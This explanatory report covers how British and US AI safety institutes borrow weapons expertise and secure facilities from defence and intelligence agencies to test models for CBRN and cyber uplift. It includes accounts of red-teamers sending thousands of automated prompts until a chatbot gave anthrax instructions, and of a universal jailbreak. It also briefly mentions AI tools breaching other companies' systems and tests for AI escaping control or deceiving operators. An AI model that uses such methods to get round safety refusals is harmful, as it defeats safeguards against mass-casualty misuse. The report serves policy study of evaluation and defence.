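# How AI safety institutes rely on defence and intelligence agencies for weapons expertise

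## What AI safety institutes do and what they borrow from security agencies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models for serious risks. Its staff get access to a model, often before the public does, and check whether it could help someone break into computer networks, make a chemical or biological weapon, or do harm on a similar scale. In Britain and the United States, developers mostly provide this access voluntarily. The institutes can warn a company, advise ministers and publish results, but they do not license models.

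Testing a chatbot for weapons risks requires weapons expertise. To judge whether its answer about a nerve agent is dangerous, for example, a tester has to know the right answer. Many people with this knowledge work in defence laboratories, nuclear weapons agencies and intelligence services (security agencies, for short), and much of what they know is secret. So the institutes borrow expertise from the security agencies, and in some cases the agencies run the tests themselves.

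### Two institutes and five names

The British institute, UK AISI, opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to that day's UK government press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It is hard to say how much this changed. Kyle said the work would stay the same, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said the focus had been on security from the start. In *Our Research Agenda*, the institute describes itself as the largest government team in the world working on AI safety and security.

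The US centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency of the Commerce Department that usually works on measurement and technical standards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the centre's testing work to the Biden administration, which used Britain's institute as one of its models. Like Britain's, the centre began as an AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026, President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term using the existing legal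 definition of artificial intelligence. By late October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

On its web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST gives the centre the job of leading "unclassified evaluations" of AI abilities that may threaten national security, and of coordinating with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence services. The mission statement does not give the centre the lead on classified testing, which takes place on secure government systems and involves questions, answers or results that only people with a security clearance may see.

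### How a weapons uplift test works

Weapons uplift is the extra ability an AI model gives a person who wants to build a weapon or mount a cyberattack, compared with what that person could do without it. A model that repeats what any university library holds may sound alarming but provide no uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) defines the baseline as whatever an adversary could achieve with other public tools, such as a search engine, the open literature and online forums.

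An uplift test needs a model, a set of tasks, a judge who knows which answers would help, and a comparison. In the best-controlled version, researchers recruit people with no training in the subject and divide them into two groups, one with the model and one with only the internet. Everyone attempts the same tasks and the judge marks the results. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results.

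Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley ran a test of this kind for *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Novices worked through eight sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers also had scores on four of the sets from experts who used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

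The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares these results with a randomized trial in which 153 people attempted practical laboratory tasks. Access to models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether novices completed the tasks, though it modestly improved their progress. The findings are compatible because answering questions about biology and doing biology are different skills. But a government that had commissioned only one of the two studies would have formed a very different view of the danger depending on which one it chose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that evidence of real-world uplift is mixed.

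The baseline can also change from internet access alone to another AI model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, compared ten novices using Beam with ten using Kimi K3, a rival model. This kind of comparison measures how much a new model adds to the help already available from AI. As existing models improve, a new one can appear harmless by this measure even if it gives novices far more help than internet access alone. The developer concluded that neither model gave novices material help, but twenty participants and a result that was not statistically significant are weak evidence for that conclusion.

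Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, so institutes also use cheaper methods. UK AISI has built more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills. Because these tests often miss the upper limit of what a model can do, it also uses what it calls expert probing, in which cyber specialists work directly with a model to see how much useful help they can get from it. Expert probing is close to red-teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it do what it should not. None of these methods is settled. In November 2026 the US centre published draft guidance, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until February 2027.

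Such a test requires weapons knowledge at three points, the first of which is the choice of tasks. Making a weapon takes many steps, and help could matter far more at the step where most attempts fail than at an easy one, so someone has to know which step that is. Researchers also cannot ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they have to find a safer substitute and judge how well it represents the original. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these tests that drew on interviews with specialists who had run them, concludes that good substitutes are hard to construct and that their quality is hard to judge.

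Then someone has to mark the answers. AI models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a marker who does not know the subject will tend to score confident but wrong answers as helpful. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) re-examined transcripts from the laboratory trial and found that the models had frequently given the novices incorrect advice. Models from 2026 did better, so the trial's reassuring result is already becoming outdated. A marker without expertise could also make the opposite, and probably worse, mistake of overlooking a dull-looking detail that a weapons scientist would recognise at once as what an attacker was missing.

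The last point is the threshold for concern. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing some step from 2% to 4%. Whether that should stop a release depends on how many people might try, what else they would need, and how much damage a success would do. The *Threshold Exceedance* framework covers only scenarios aimed at 100 casualties or more. That limit is clear enough, but someone still has to judge how much help an attacker would need to reach it. In the Beam trial, two outside specialists worked with the testing firm's experts on the indicators, the marking criteria and their weights. Different specialists might well have arrived at a different score, even with the same model and participants.

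### What the institutes borrow

Four organisations hold much of the relevant expertise in the two countries.

- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Scientists at its laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, design and look after the warheads, and its staff have tested commercial AI models for nuclear risks.
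- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the US signals intelligence and code-making service, and belongs to the defence department. Under an executive order of June 2026 it leads the development of classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).
- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the British defence ministry's science body. It includes Porton Down, where government scientists study chemical and biological weapons in order to defend against them, and it is a partner of UK AISI.
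- Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) is Britain's signals intelligence service. Its public face is the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises the country on cyber security and also works with UK AISI.

The US centre works with the agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings several departments together to test AI models for national security risks.

The "expertise" that the institutes borrow from defence and intelligence agencies includes people, knowledge and secure facilities. A chemist from Porton Down, for example, might spend a week reading a model's answers. An agency might also share knowledge, such as a list of the steps where amateurs usually fail, which an institute's own staff could use without a chemist in the room. In a secure facility, such as a guarded building with a computer network cut off from the internet, testers can run a model and store the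 questions.

The fourth is legal permission to handle secrets, and nuclear weapons are the clearest example. US law treats information about them as Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If a physicist at a civilian institute used published textbooks to work out something about warhead design, to check a model's answer, the resulting notes would be secret. The physicist would need the government's permission to keep them or show them to a colleague.

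An institute can replace some of what it borrows from security agencies, but not all of it. It can pay for a secure building. It can hire a retired weapons scientist, though the scientist's duty of secrecy continues after the job ends, so the institute may not be free to use what the scientist knows. Only the government can grant permission, including security clearances, and it can take that permission back. An institute that depends on a security agency for clearances can therefore lose the ability to do the work at all.

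### Independence and credibility

An institute's independence is its freedom to choose what it tests, to reach its own findings and to publish them. It can have some of these freedoms without the others.

DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, is a small example of a test whose subject was chosen by someone other than the tester. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published it in October 2026 under an agreement with the US centre. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government had chosen chemistry. Experts then compiled the questions, and Scale tested about thirty models on them and announced the scores. Similarly, an institute that took its list of topics from a security agency might report only accurate findings, but it would have none on the topics the agency left out.

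An institute may be free to reach its own conclusions and still be unable to show outsiders how it reached them. The AI Security Institute states that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and aims because the work is sensitive, and its research agenda omits the details of its dual-use science work. This secrecy is not evidence that anyone pressures the institute over its findings. Disclosure can also be limited for reasons unrelated to security agencies. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to new models but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

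An institute's freedom over its findings is probably the hardest part to observe from outside. If a borrowed expert decides the score and nobody at the institute knows enough to check it, the institute is putting its name to someone else's judgement. That judgement may be excellent, but the arrangement leaves room for steering (a state interfering with a test or report to get a result that suits it), which the institute might not notice.

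A finding's credibility is separate from its accuracy. It depends on how much reason outsiders, especially rival states, have to believe the finding. Suppose the US centre correctly reported that no American model gives useful help with nerve agents. A Chinese official could still reasonably doubt the report, because the centre's published mission includes representing US interests abroad and assessing the AI systems of America's adversaries. If a panel of admired academics with no ties to any defence ministry cleared the same models without knowing which step in making the weapon is the hard one, their report might convince everybody and still be wrong.

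### Vouching for a ban

An institute's dependence on security agencies matters more if it has to answer to other countries as well as its own. Suppose states agreed to ban AI systems from helping anyone build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or mount serious cyberattacks, and each government had its own institute certify to other states that its country was keeping the agreement. That dependence could make the institute's certificate better informed, less believable, or both.

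The person best able to recognise a dangerous answer from an AI model may be a serving weapons scientist, whom a rival government has particular reason to distrust. Seeing the questions, the model's answers and the marking scheme might persuade that government to trust the results, but these are also what secrecy law is most likely to keep from it.

No such treaty exists, but the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, recently called for a broader international agreement. On 30 November 2026 he urged nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Burnham had received a letter from UK AISI the day before and read from it to a committee of MPs. It warned that AI companies now use AI to build their next models (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Burnham wants to use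 Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a "Manchester Compact", which would include independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, 2026). The proposal centres on human control of AI, not on weapons, but UK AISI would presumably carry out the checks in Britain, and other governments would have to decide whether a body that works with Dstl and GCHQ counts as independent.

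## The case for letting security agencies do the testing

Some people want the security agencies to run the tests themselves, because an institute that has to borrow its weapons experts, its secure computers and its permission to handle secrets looks a little like a middleman. The United States has partly adopted this approach. Nuclear weapons staff have tested a commercial chatbot inside a Top Secret computer system, and an executive order of June 2026 gave the director of the NSA a leading role in deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need the government's attention.

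### Why an outsider may not recognise a dangerous answer

If a civilian writes a test of an AI model's nuclear weapons knowledge from published sources, a perfect score shows only that the model knows the open literature, which a determined weapon-builder could read anyway. The frightening case is a model that combines published pieces into something nobody has published, such as a missing dimension or the reason an obvious design fails. Even a good outside physicist might be unable to check that answer, while a weapons designer could well know at once whether it was right. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests before it stopped in 1992, and much of what its scientists learned from them is still secret.

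This argument gets stronger as models improve, because a textbook author can grade a model that mostly repeats textbooks but not one that works out things the textbooks don't contain.

A good test is also dangerous in itself. A useful test of a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons should concentrate on the steps where weapons projects fail, and its answer sheet would explain how to get past them. Someone who stole both might have a better guide to building a weapon than any model response the test was meant to detect. A list of hacking tasks is probably less dangerous, but it could still show a foreign intelligence service what the NSA finds difficult and which weaknesses it knows about.

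If test questions leak, a developer could also train its model on them, and the score would then measure memory. Any exam has this problem, and it is a reason to keep the questions secret, whoever holds them. The argument for a security agency in particular depends on the other danger, that the questions would help somebody build a bomb.

### What the Atomic Energy Act forbids

For nuclear weapons, the law largely determines who can do the testing. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the plutonium and enriched uranium that go into them, and on the use of such materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Most government information becomes secret only when an official decides it should be, but Restricted Data is secret from the start, which is why lawyers call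 it "born secret". Anyone who wants to see it needs a background investigation and a clearance. Someone who passes it on with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country can go to prison for up to ten years.

A company writing its own test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge can ask questions whose answers the government has declassified, but those answers are probably in print, so the questions show little. If the government has not declassified an answer, the answer sheet becomes Restricted Data as soon as an employee gets it right, and the company has no lawful place to keep it. Hiring a retired weapons designer to mark the model's answers does not help, because marking one correct confirms a secret. The Energy Department tells people with clearances not to confirm or deny classified information even after it has appeared in the press. A correct answer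 from the model may also be Restricted Data, and it would be stored on a commercial server.

The rule's reach is uncertain. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that the journalist Howard Morland had put together from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own deductions secret. A company that wrote its own test might therefore win in court, but its lawyers would be unlikely to recommend taking the risk.

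Developers have run into these limits. In 2024 OpenAI wrote in the system card for its o1 model (the safety report published with the model) that a comprehensive nuclear evaluation "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". Working without classified information, the company had experts talk freely with the model about the steps of weapons development and tested it on 222 multiple-choice questions about nuclear engineering. OpenAI concluded that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone build a nuclear weapon, but added that the assessment was "limited by what we can test". Elon Musk's company xAI reported in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that it did not evaluate nuclear or radiological abilities at all, and cited existing controls on proliferation as a reason to think the risk of misuse was low.

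The Act covers only nuclear matters. Governments also keep secrets about nerve agents, pathogens and hacking, but only when officials decide to classify the information. If a chemist works out the answer to a hard question from published papers, that answer is not automatically secret. For these subjects, the case for the agencies has to rest on their greater expertise, and people disagree about how much expertise exists elsewhere.

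### How nuclear weapons staff tested Claude

In the best-documented example of a security agency doing this work, NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to find out whether people could use it to develop nuclear weapons. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had run a leading AI model in a Top Secret environment. Such an environment at least lets cleared staff ask questions that a company could not lawfully keep on its own servers.

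The White House then made such testing a general policy. President Biden's October 2024 *Memorandum on Advancing the United States* gave NNSA 120 days to work towards rapid, systematic tests of nuclear and radiological risks. It called for classified and unclassified tests, including some with Restricted Data, and for close coordination with the NSA and the US centre, then called the AI Safety Institute. The pilot with Anthropic was due to run until February 2025 and included a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

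After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a defence. By Anthropic's account, NNSA staff used what they had learned to write a list of risk indicators, signs that a conversation is about making a weapon and not about reactors, medicine or policy. They kept the list at a level of secrecy that let them share it with the company. Anthropic's staff then turned it into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones, much as a spam filter sorts email.

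NNSA and Anthropic still had to check whether the classifier agreed with the experts, but NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from NNSA to generate more than 300 artificial ones, as FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process. In 2025 the company announced an accuracy of 96% and began using the classifier on a share of real Claude conversations.

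NNSA, a weapons agency, worked directly with Anthropic, the developer. Anthropic also had an agreement with the AI Safety Institute to test its models for national security risks, but its account of the nuclear work describes no role for the institute. For people who want the agencies to do the testing, this is a point in the arrangement's favour, because NNSA's knowledge and Anthropic's engineering produced a working safeguard without a third body.

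### What 96% accuracy means

The headline figure is that the classifier labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and raised no false alarms, so every mistake was a dangerous prompt that it passed as harmless. Axios had to correct its story, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, which first said that the classifier had mislabelled harmless conversations.

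The classifier's mistakes made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the dangerous ones, so about 73% of the prompts must have been dangerous (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were dangerous and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

The test included only 80 harmless prompts, so a classifier that wrongly flagged almost 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through them without a mistake. Harmless users also make up a much larger share of real use than of the test. Suppose 100,000 conversations touch on nuclear subjects and ten of them come from people who want a weapon. With a false alarm rate of just 1%, the classifier would flag about 1,000 innocent conversations along with nine or ten dangerous ones. A classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.99% of the time. The 96% figure therefore depends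 heavily on the mix of prompts Anthropic chose and does not apply to ordinary use.

When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, Anthropic found that the classifier flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, classed them as harmless. The classifier also flagged conversations by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic reports that the classifier works well on real conversations, but has given no error rates for them.

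The test's public results, from 300 artificial prompts, show that Anthropic's engineers copied NNSA's judgement faithfully. That is a real achievement, since most of those engineers presumably could not have made the judgement themselves. The results do not show how the classifier would fare against someone who breaks a weapons project into a hundred innocent-looking questions, or whether Claude could have helped such a person in the first place. The red-teaming addressed the second question, but the public does not know what the weapons scientists concluded. Anthropic did not disclose the findings when it announced the pilot, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations.

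Supporters of agency testing can defend withholding the results. If testers published that a particular model gave good answers on a particular step, would-be bomb-makers would learn which model to use and what to ask. This justifies withholding the details, but it is a weaker reason to withhold a one-line verdict on whether the model provided uplift.

Readers also can't easily tell from the companies' main findings who does their nuclear testing now. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) opens with ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement, but none for nuclear risk. The executive summary of Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 concentrates on chemical and biological risk, AI research, alignment and hacking. It credits outside testing to METR, a non-profit evaluator.

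### Executive Order 14409

The NNSA work began as a pilot with a single company. In June 2026 President Trump set up a broader arrangement covering hacking, with the NSA at its centre. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave a group of departments 60 days to do two things.

They had to develop a classified benchmark, which is a standard set of tests, for the cyber abilities of AI models, and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order leaves this decision to the director of the NSA, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber defence agency, among others. Read strictly, the decision is only about where to set the threshold. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official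 says* takes it to include deciding which models meet the threshold. The practical difference is small, since whoever sets a secret threshold is well placed to say which models meet it. NIST, the US centre's parent agency, must be consulted on the programme as a whole, but the order does not name it among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model counts as covered. If it does, they could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developers choose these partners together, and the partners may get the model before the public does.

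The order bars the government from using these provisions to create a licence. Developers may decline to take part, and nothing in this part of the order lets the NSA stop a model's release, even if it finds that the model is extremely good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service notes that this would leave gaps if major developers stay away, the criteria are narrow, or 30 days is too short to find the problem. But calling the testing "voluntary" may be a little misleading when the government has other ways to apply pressure. The Service also notes that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

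The order also does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The legal and practical case for secret testing is strongest for nuclear weapons, but the most developed American system of secret testing covers hacking, where no law like the Atomic Energy Act restricts civilians. The argument for using the NSA is that it employs people who break into foreign networks for a living, and they are presumably good judges of whether a model could do the same.

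### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August 2026 that the framework was complete. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) noted that this came days after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026). The day after the announcement, officials went over the framework with a group of companies, and *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reported that nobody else would see it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) appeared.

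Some of the framework's contents are known from people who attended the briefing or heard about it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Developers should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's own employees may have limited use of it. Officials from several agencies, not only the NSA, will run the review.

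The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and change. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reports that the White House told developers about this exclusion on the same day that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI. The exclusion matters because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot release powerful open-weight models. The NSA can download and test those models without permission, but by then attackers can download them too, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

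The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland in late August, "We want access to all the models." He did not say which companies had agreed or whether the NSA had received an unreleased model. As Defense One points out, access could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government system, or getting one for security testing.

The NSA wants to use models as well as test them. A presidential memorandum issued three days after the order told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. Defense One, citing *The New York Times*, reports that the NSA is already using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Supporters can reasonably say that people who use a tool for real operations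 will understand it better than people who only examine it. But the agency judging whether a model's hacking abilities are dangerous may also want those abilities for its own use.

### Who wants the agencies to do it

Few people argue that security agencies alone should do the testing. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, is often cited as a supporter because of a remark he made at a Politico conference in May 2026. In the original report, Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Himes was talking about making sure that the NSA has the most capable hacking tools when he said "it would be insane not to do that". But he also said that the Commerce Department should have a role. The NSA could have early access while a civilian institute ran its own tests, so his remark is weaker support for the view than it seems.

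Some White House officials went further and proposed putting an AI evaluation centre inside the intelligence community, which Commerce officials were resisting, according to a *Washington Post* account cited in the same report. The order that followed a few weeks later did not create the centre, but it gave the most important technical decision to the head of an intelligence agency.

Wendin Smith, then an associate administrator at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), made a narrower claim, telling Axios that the agency's expertise was "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". Marina Favaro, Anthropic's national security policy lead, agreed that the government has unique expertise in certain national security risks. Both had an interest in making the partnership look good, but it is hard to see who would dispute their claim when it comes to nuclear weapons.

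Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would put the testing in the Energy Department and make it compulsory. Their Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, applies to any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Its developer would have to join a programme of "standardized and classified testing" and hand over the code, training data and model on request. Deploying a system without taking part would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The tests would cover far more than weapons, including whether AI systems could escape human control or deceive their operators. The energy secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

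The senators' reasons differ somewhat from those of the NSA's supporters. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, they complain that the technology's risks are growing "unchecked and underreported" and promise "real transparency". They distrust the companies and want a government department with the power to inspect them. The Energy Department suits that purpose because it already runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is not a spy agency. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, which tracks the bill, lists its last action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the day the senators introduced it. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends in January 2027.

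### Can anyone check the work?

The obvious objection to all of these arrangements is that nobody outside can tell whether the tests are any good. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies this objection to the NSA director, who under the order both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. No outsider with the right expertise is in a position to catch a mistake in the benchmark. Even with good intentions, the tasks might be too easy or the testers might not draw out the model's full abilities, and a secret test with either fault would produce results that look reliable for years.

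The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the public will not know the criteria, which companies are involved or the reasoning behind any result. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules than Cato does, told followers that a rulebook known only to technology companies "doesn't work". Hale (2026) reports in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* that the dispute had reached the courts by September. Gizmodo notes in *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* that officials had also told the US centre in June to pause its public reports on AI models. This left less civilian work to compare with the secret work.

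Supporters of agency testing reasonably reply that people with clearances can check a test without making it public. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill provides for classified assessments by independent third parties and for blind evaluations, in which the assessors would not know which model they were judging. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a similar check on the NSA's benchmark by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can also ask questions behind closed doors.

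This would catch many honest mistakes and is much better than no check, but it is less reassuring about mistakes that an agency would prefer to keep quiet. The research centres in the proposal work under contract to the defence department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the companies but not of the defence department. The bill requires outside assessments only "to the extent feasible", and the department whose work is being assessed would run the programme that arranges them. Checkers with security clearance also cannot show the public why a test is sound, only say that it is.

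The reply also covers only part of what the government has kept secret. The arguments about dangerous test questions apply to the benchmark and the threshold, which the order classifies. The order does not classify the framework, but the government has kept that secret too. When Axios asked about this, a White House official said the administration had no duty to publicise something just because it was unclassified. That may be true, but it is unrelated to weapons expertise. The framework's rules on how long the government may keep a model, or who qualifies as a trusted partner, would not help someone attack a power station, as stolen test answers could.

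## The case for a civilian institute that borrows cleared experts

Much of the work of testing an AI model requires no secret knowledge of weapons. Testers must negotiate access with the developer, get past the model's refusals, run each task many times, check whether differences in scores could be due to chance, and write the report. Supporters of a middle view therefore want a civilian body to be responsible for the tests, the judgement and the report, and to call on security agencies only for knowledge that nobody else has. A weapons chemist, for example, would tell the institute which steps in making a weapon are hard and help mark the answers.

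Britain has organised its testing largely on these lines. The United States has done so for the unclassified part of the work.

### Why put civilians in charge

A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so testers who stop at the first refusal can overestimate its safety. A reporter for The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) watched four AI experts at UK AISI try to get a recipe for anthrax out of a chatbot. When direct requests failed, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. Xander Davies, a computer scientist, leads the institute's red team. A defence laboratory with excellent anthrax specialists could still miss what a model can produce if its staff didn't know how to get past refusals. Tests like this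 need a weapons expert mainly at the end, to judge whether the recipe would work.

The laboratory could hire computer scientists too, but they are scarce and expensive. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies for salaries that mostly stop at £145,000. The institute offers them early access to new models. Its summer 2026 job notice, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, also lists opportunities to publish and to work with outside researchers. Fewer of them would probably join an intelligence service, where they could say little about their work.

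The next argument is that AI companies will be more open with a civilian body. They have been open with the US and UK institutes. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave both institutes versions of its models with no safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards, and internal documents on known weaknesses. Testers could also see the scores that Anthropic's classifiers gave their attempts, so they knew whether they were getting closer. The company and the institutes were in daily contact at critical times. The government testers found a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards on many questions, and Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because of it.

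Other companies have made similar arrangements. UK AISI says it has a research partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared access to data. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

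None of this proves that the companies would have been less open with a security agency. Anthropic let NNSA staff red-team its models for a year, and its praise for the institutes may reflect its interest in good relations with both governments. But developers have good reason to prefer a civilian institute. An intelligence service that discovers a universal jailbreak might want to keep it secret and use it, whereas a civilian institute can do little with it except report it. A developer with customers in many countries would also find it easier to explain that a standards agency had examined its model than that the NSA had.

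Allied governments may also find a civilian body easier to deal with. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* describes a May 2026 agreement between UK AISI and its Australian counterpart to share research findings and information about what the newest models can do. This is a weak example, because British and Australian intelligence services have shared secrets through an intelligence partnership for decades and could presumably have shared this information too. The argument is stronger for Japan, India and Singapore, which have their own institutes but do not belong to that partnership.

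### How Britain divides the work

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and answers to the technology secretary, while Dstl answers to the defence secretary and GCHQ to the foreign secretary. No security agency is in UK AISI's chain of command, so it works with them as a partner.

The government announced several of these partnerships when it renamed the institute in February 2025. Dstl would help assess the risks of advanced AI. The Home Office, which is responsible for policing and counter-terrorism, would run a joint team with the institute on criminal uses of AI. The institute would also draw on the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership the government had launched three months earlier. The Alan Turing Institute's *Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR)* lists members from Oxford, Queen's University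 Belfast, the Turing Institute, two ministries, the innovation company Plexal and the intelligence agencies.

The AI Security Institute says that specialists from the National Cyber Security Centre and LASR help its staff identify how AI could cause serious harm through cyberattacks. The institute's staff then work out which skills a model would need in each scenario and build tests for those skills. For the most demanding tests, cyber and AI specialists work in one team and measure how much human help an AI agent needs to finish a task.

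In its work on crime, the institute similarly drew on outsiders' knowledge and ran the test itself. Government partners helped it write a set of requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without the auditors noticing. Some requests were openly criminal, and others could have had an innocent purpose. The institute reworded them to make a much larger set, gave these to a range of models, and had another AI model sort the replies into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals.

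This is close to what supporters of the middle view want, but it gives the security agencies the most influence at the start, when someone decides which dangers to test for. UK AISI's staff would need enough knowledge of their own to add scenarios their partners left out.

The AI Security Institute also hires people with security experience. Its employees come from intelligence agencies as well as universities and technology companies, and its *About* page mentions people from the national security community among its policy, operations and strategy staff. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in the first half of 2026, had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell have since taken over as directors, and both signed the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

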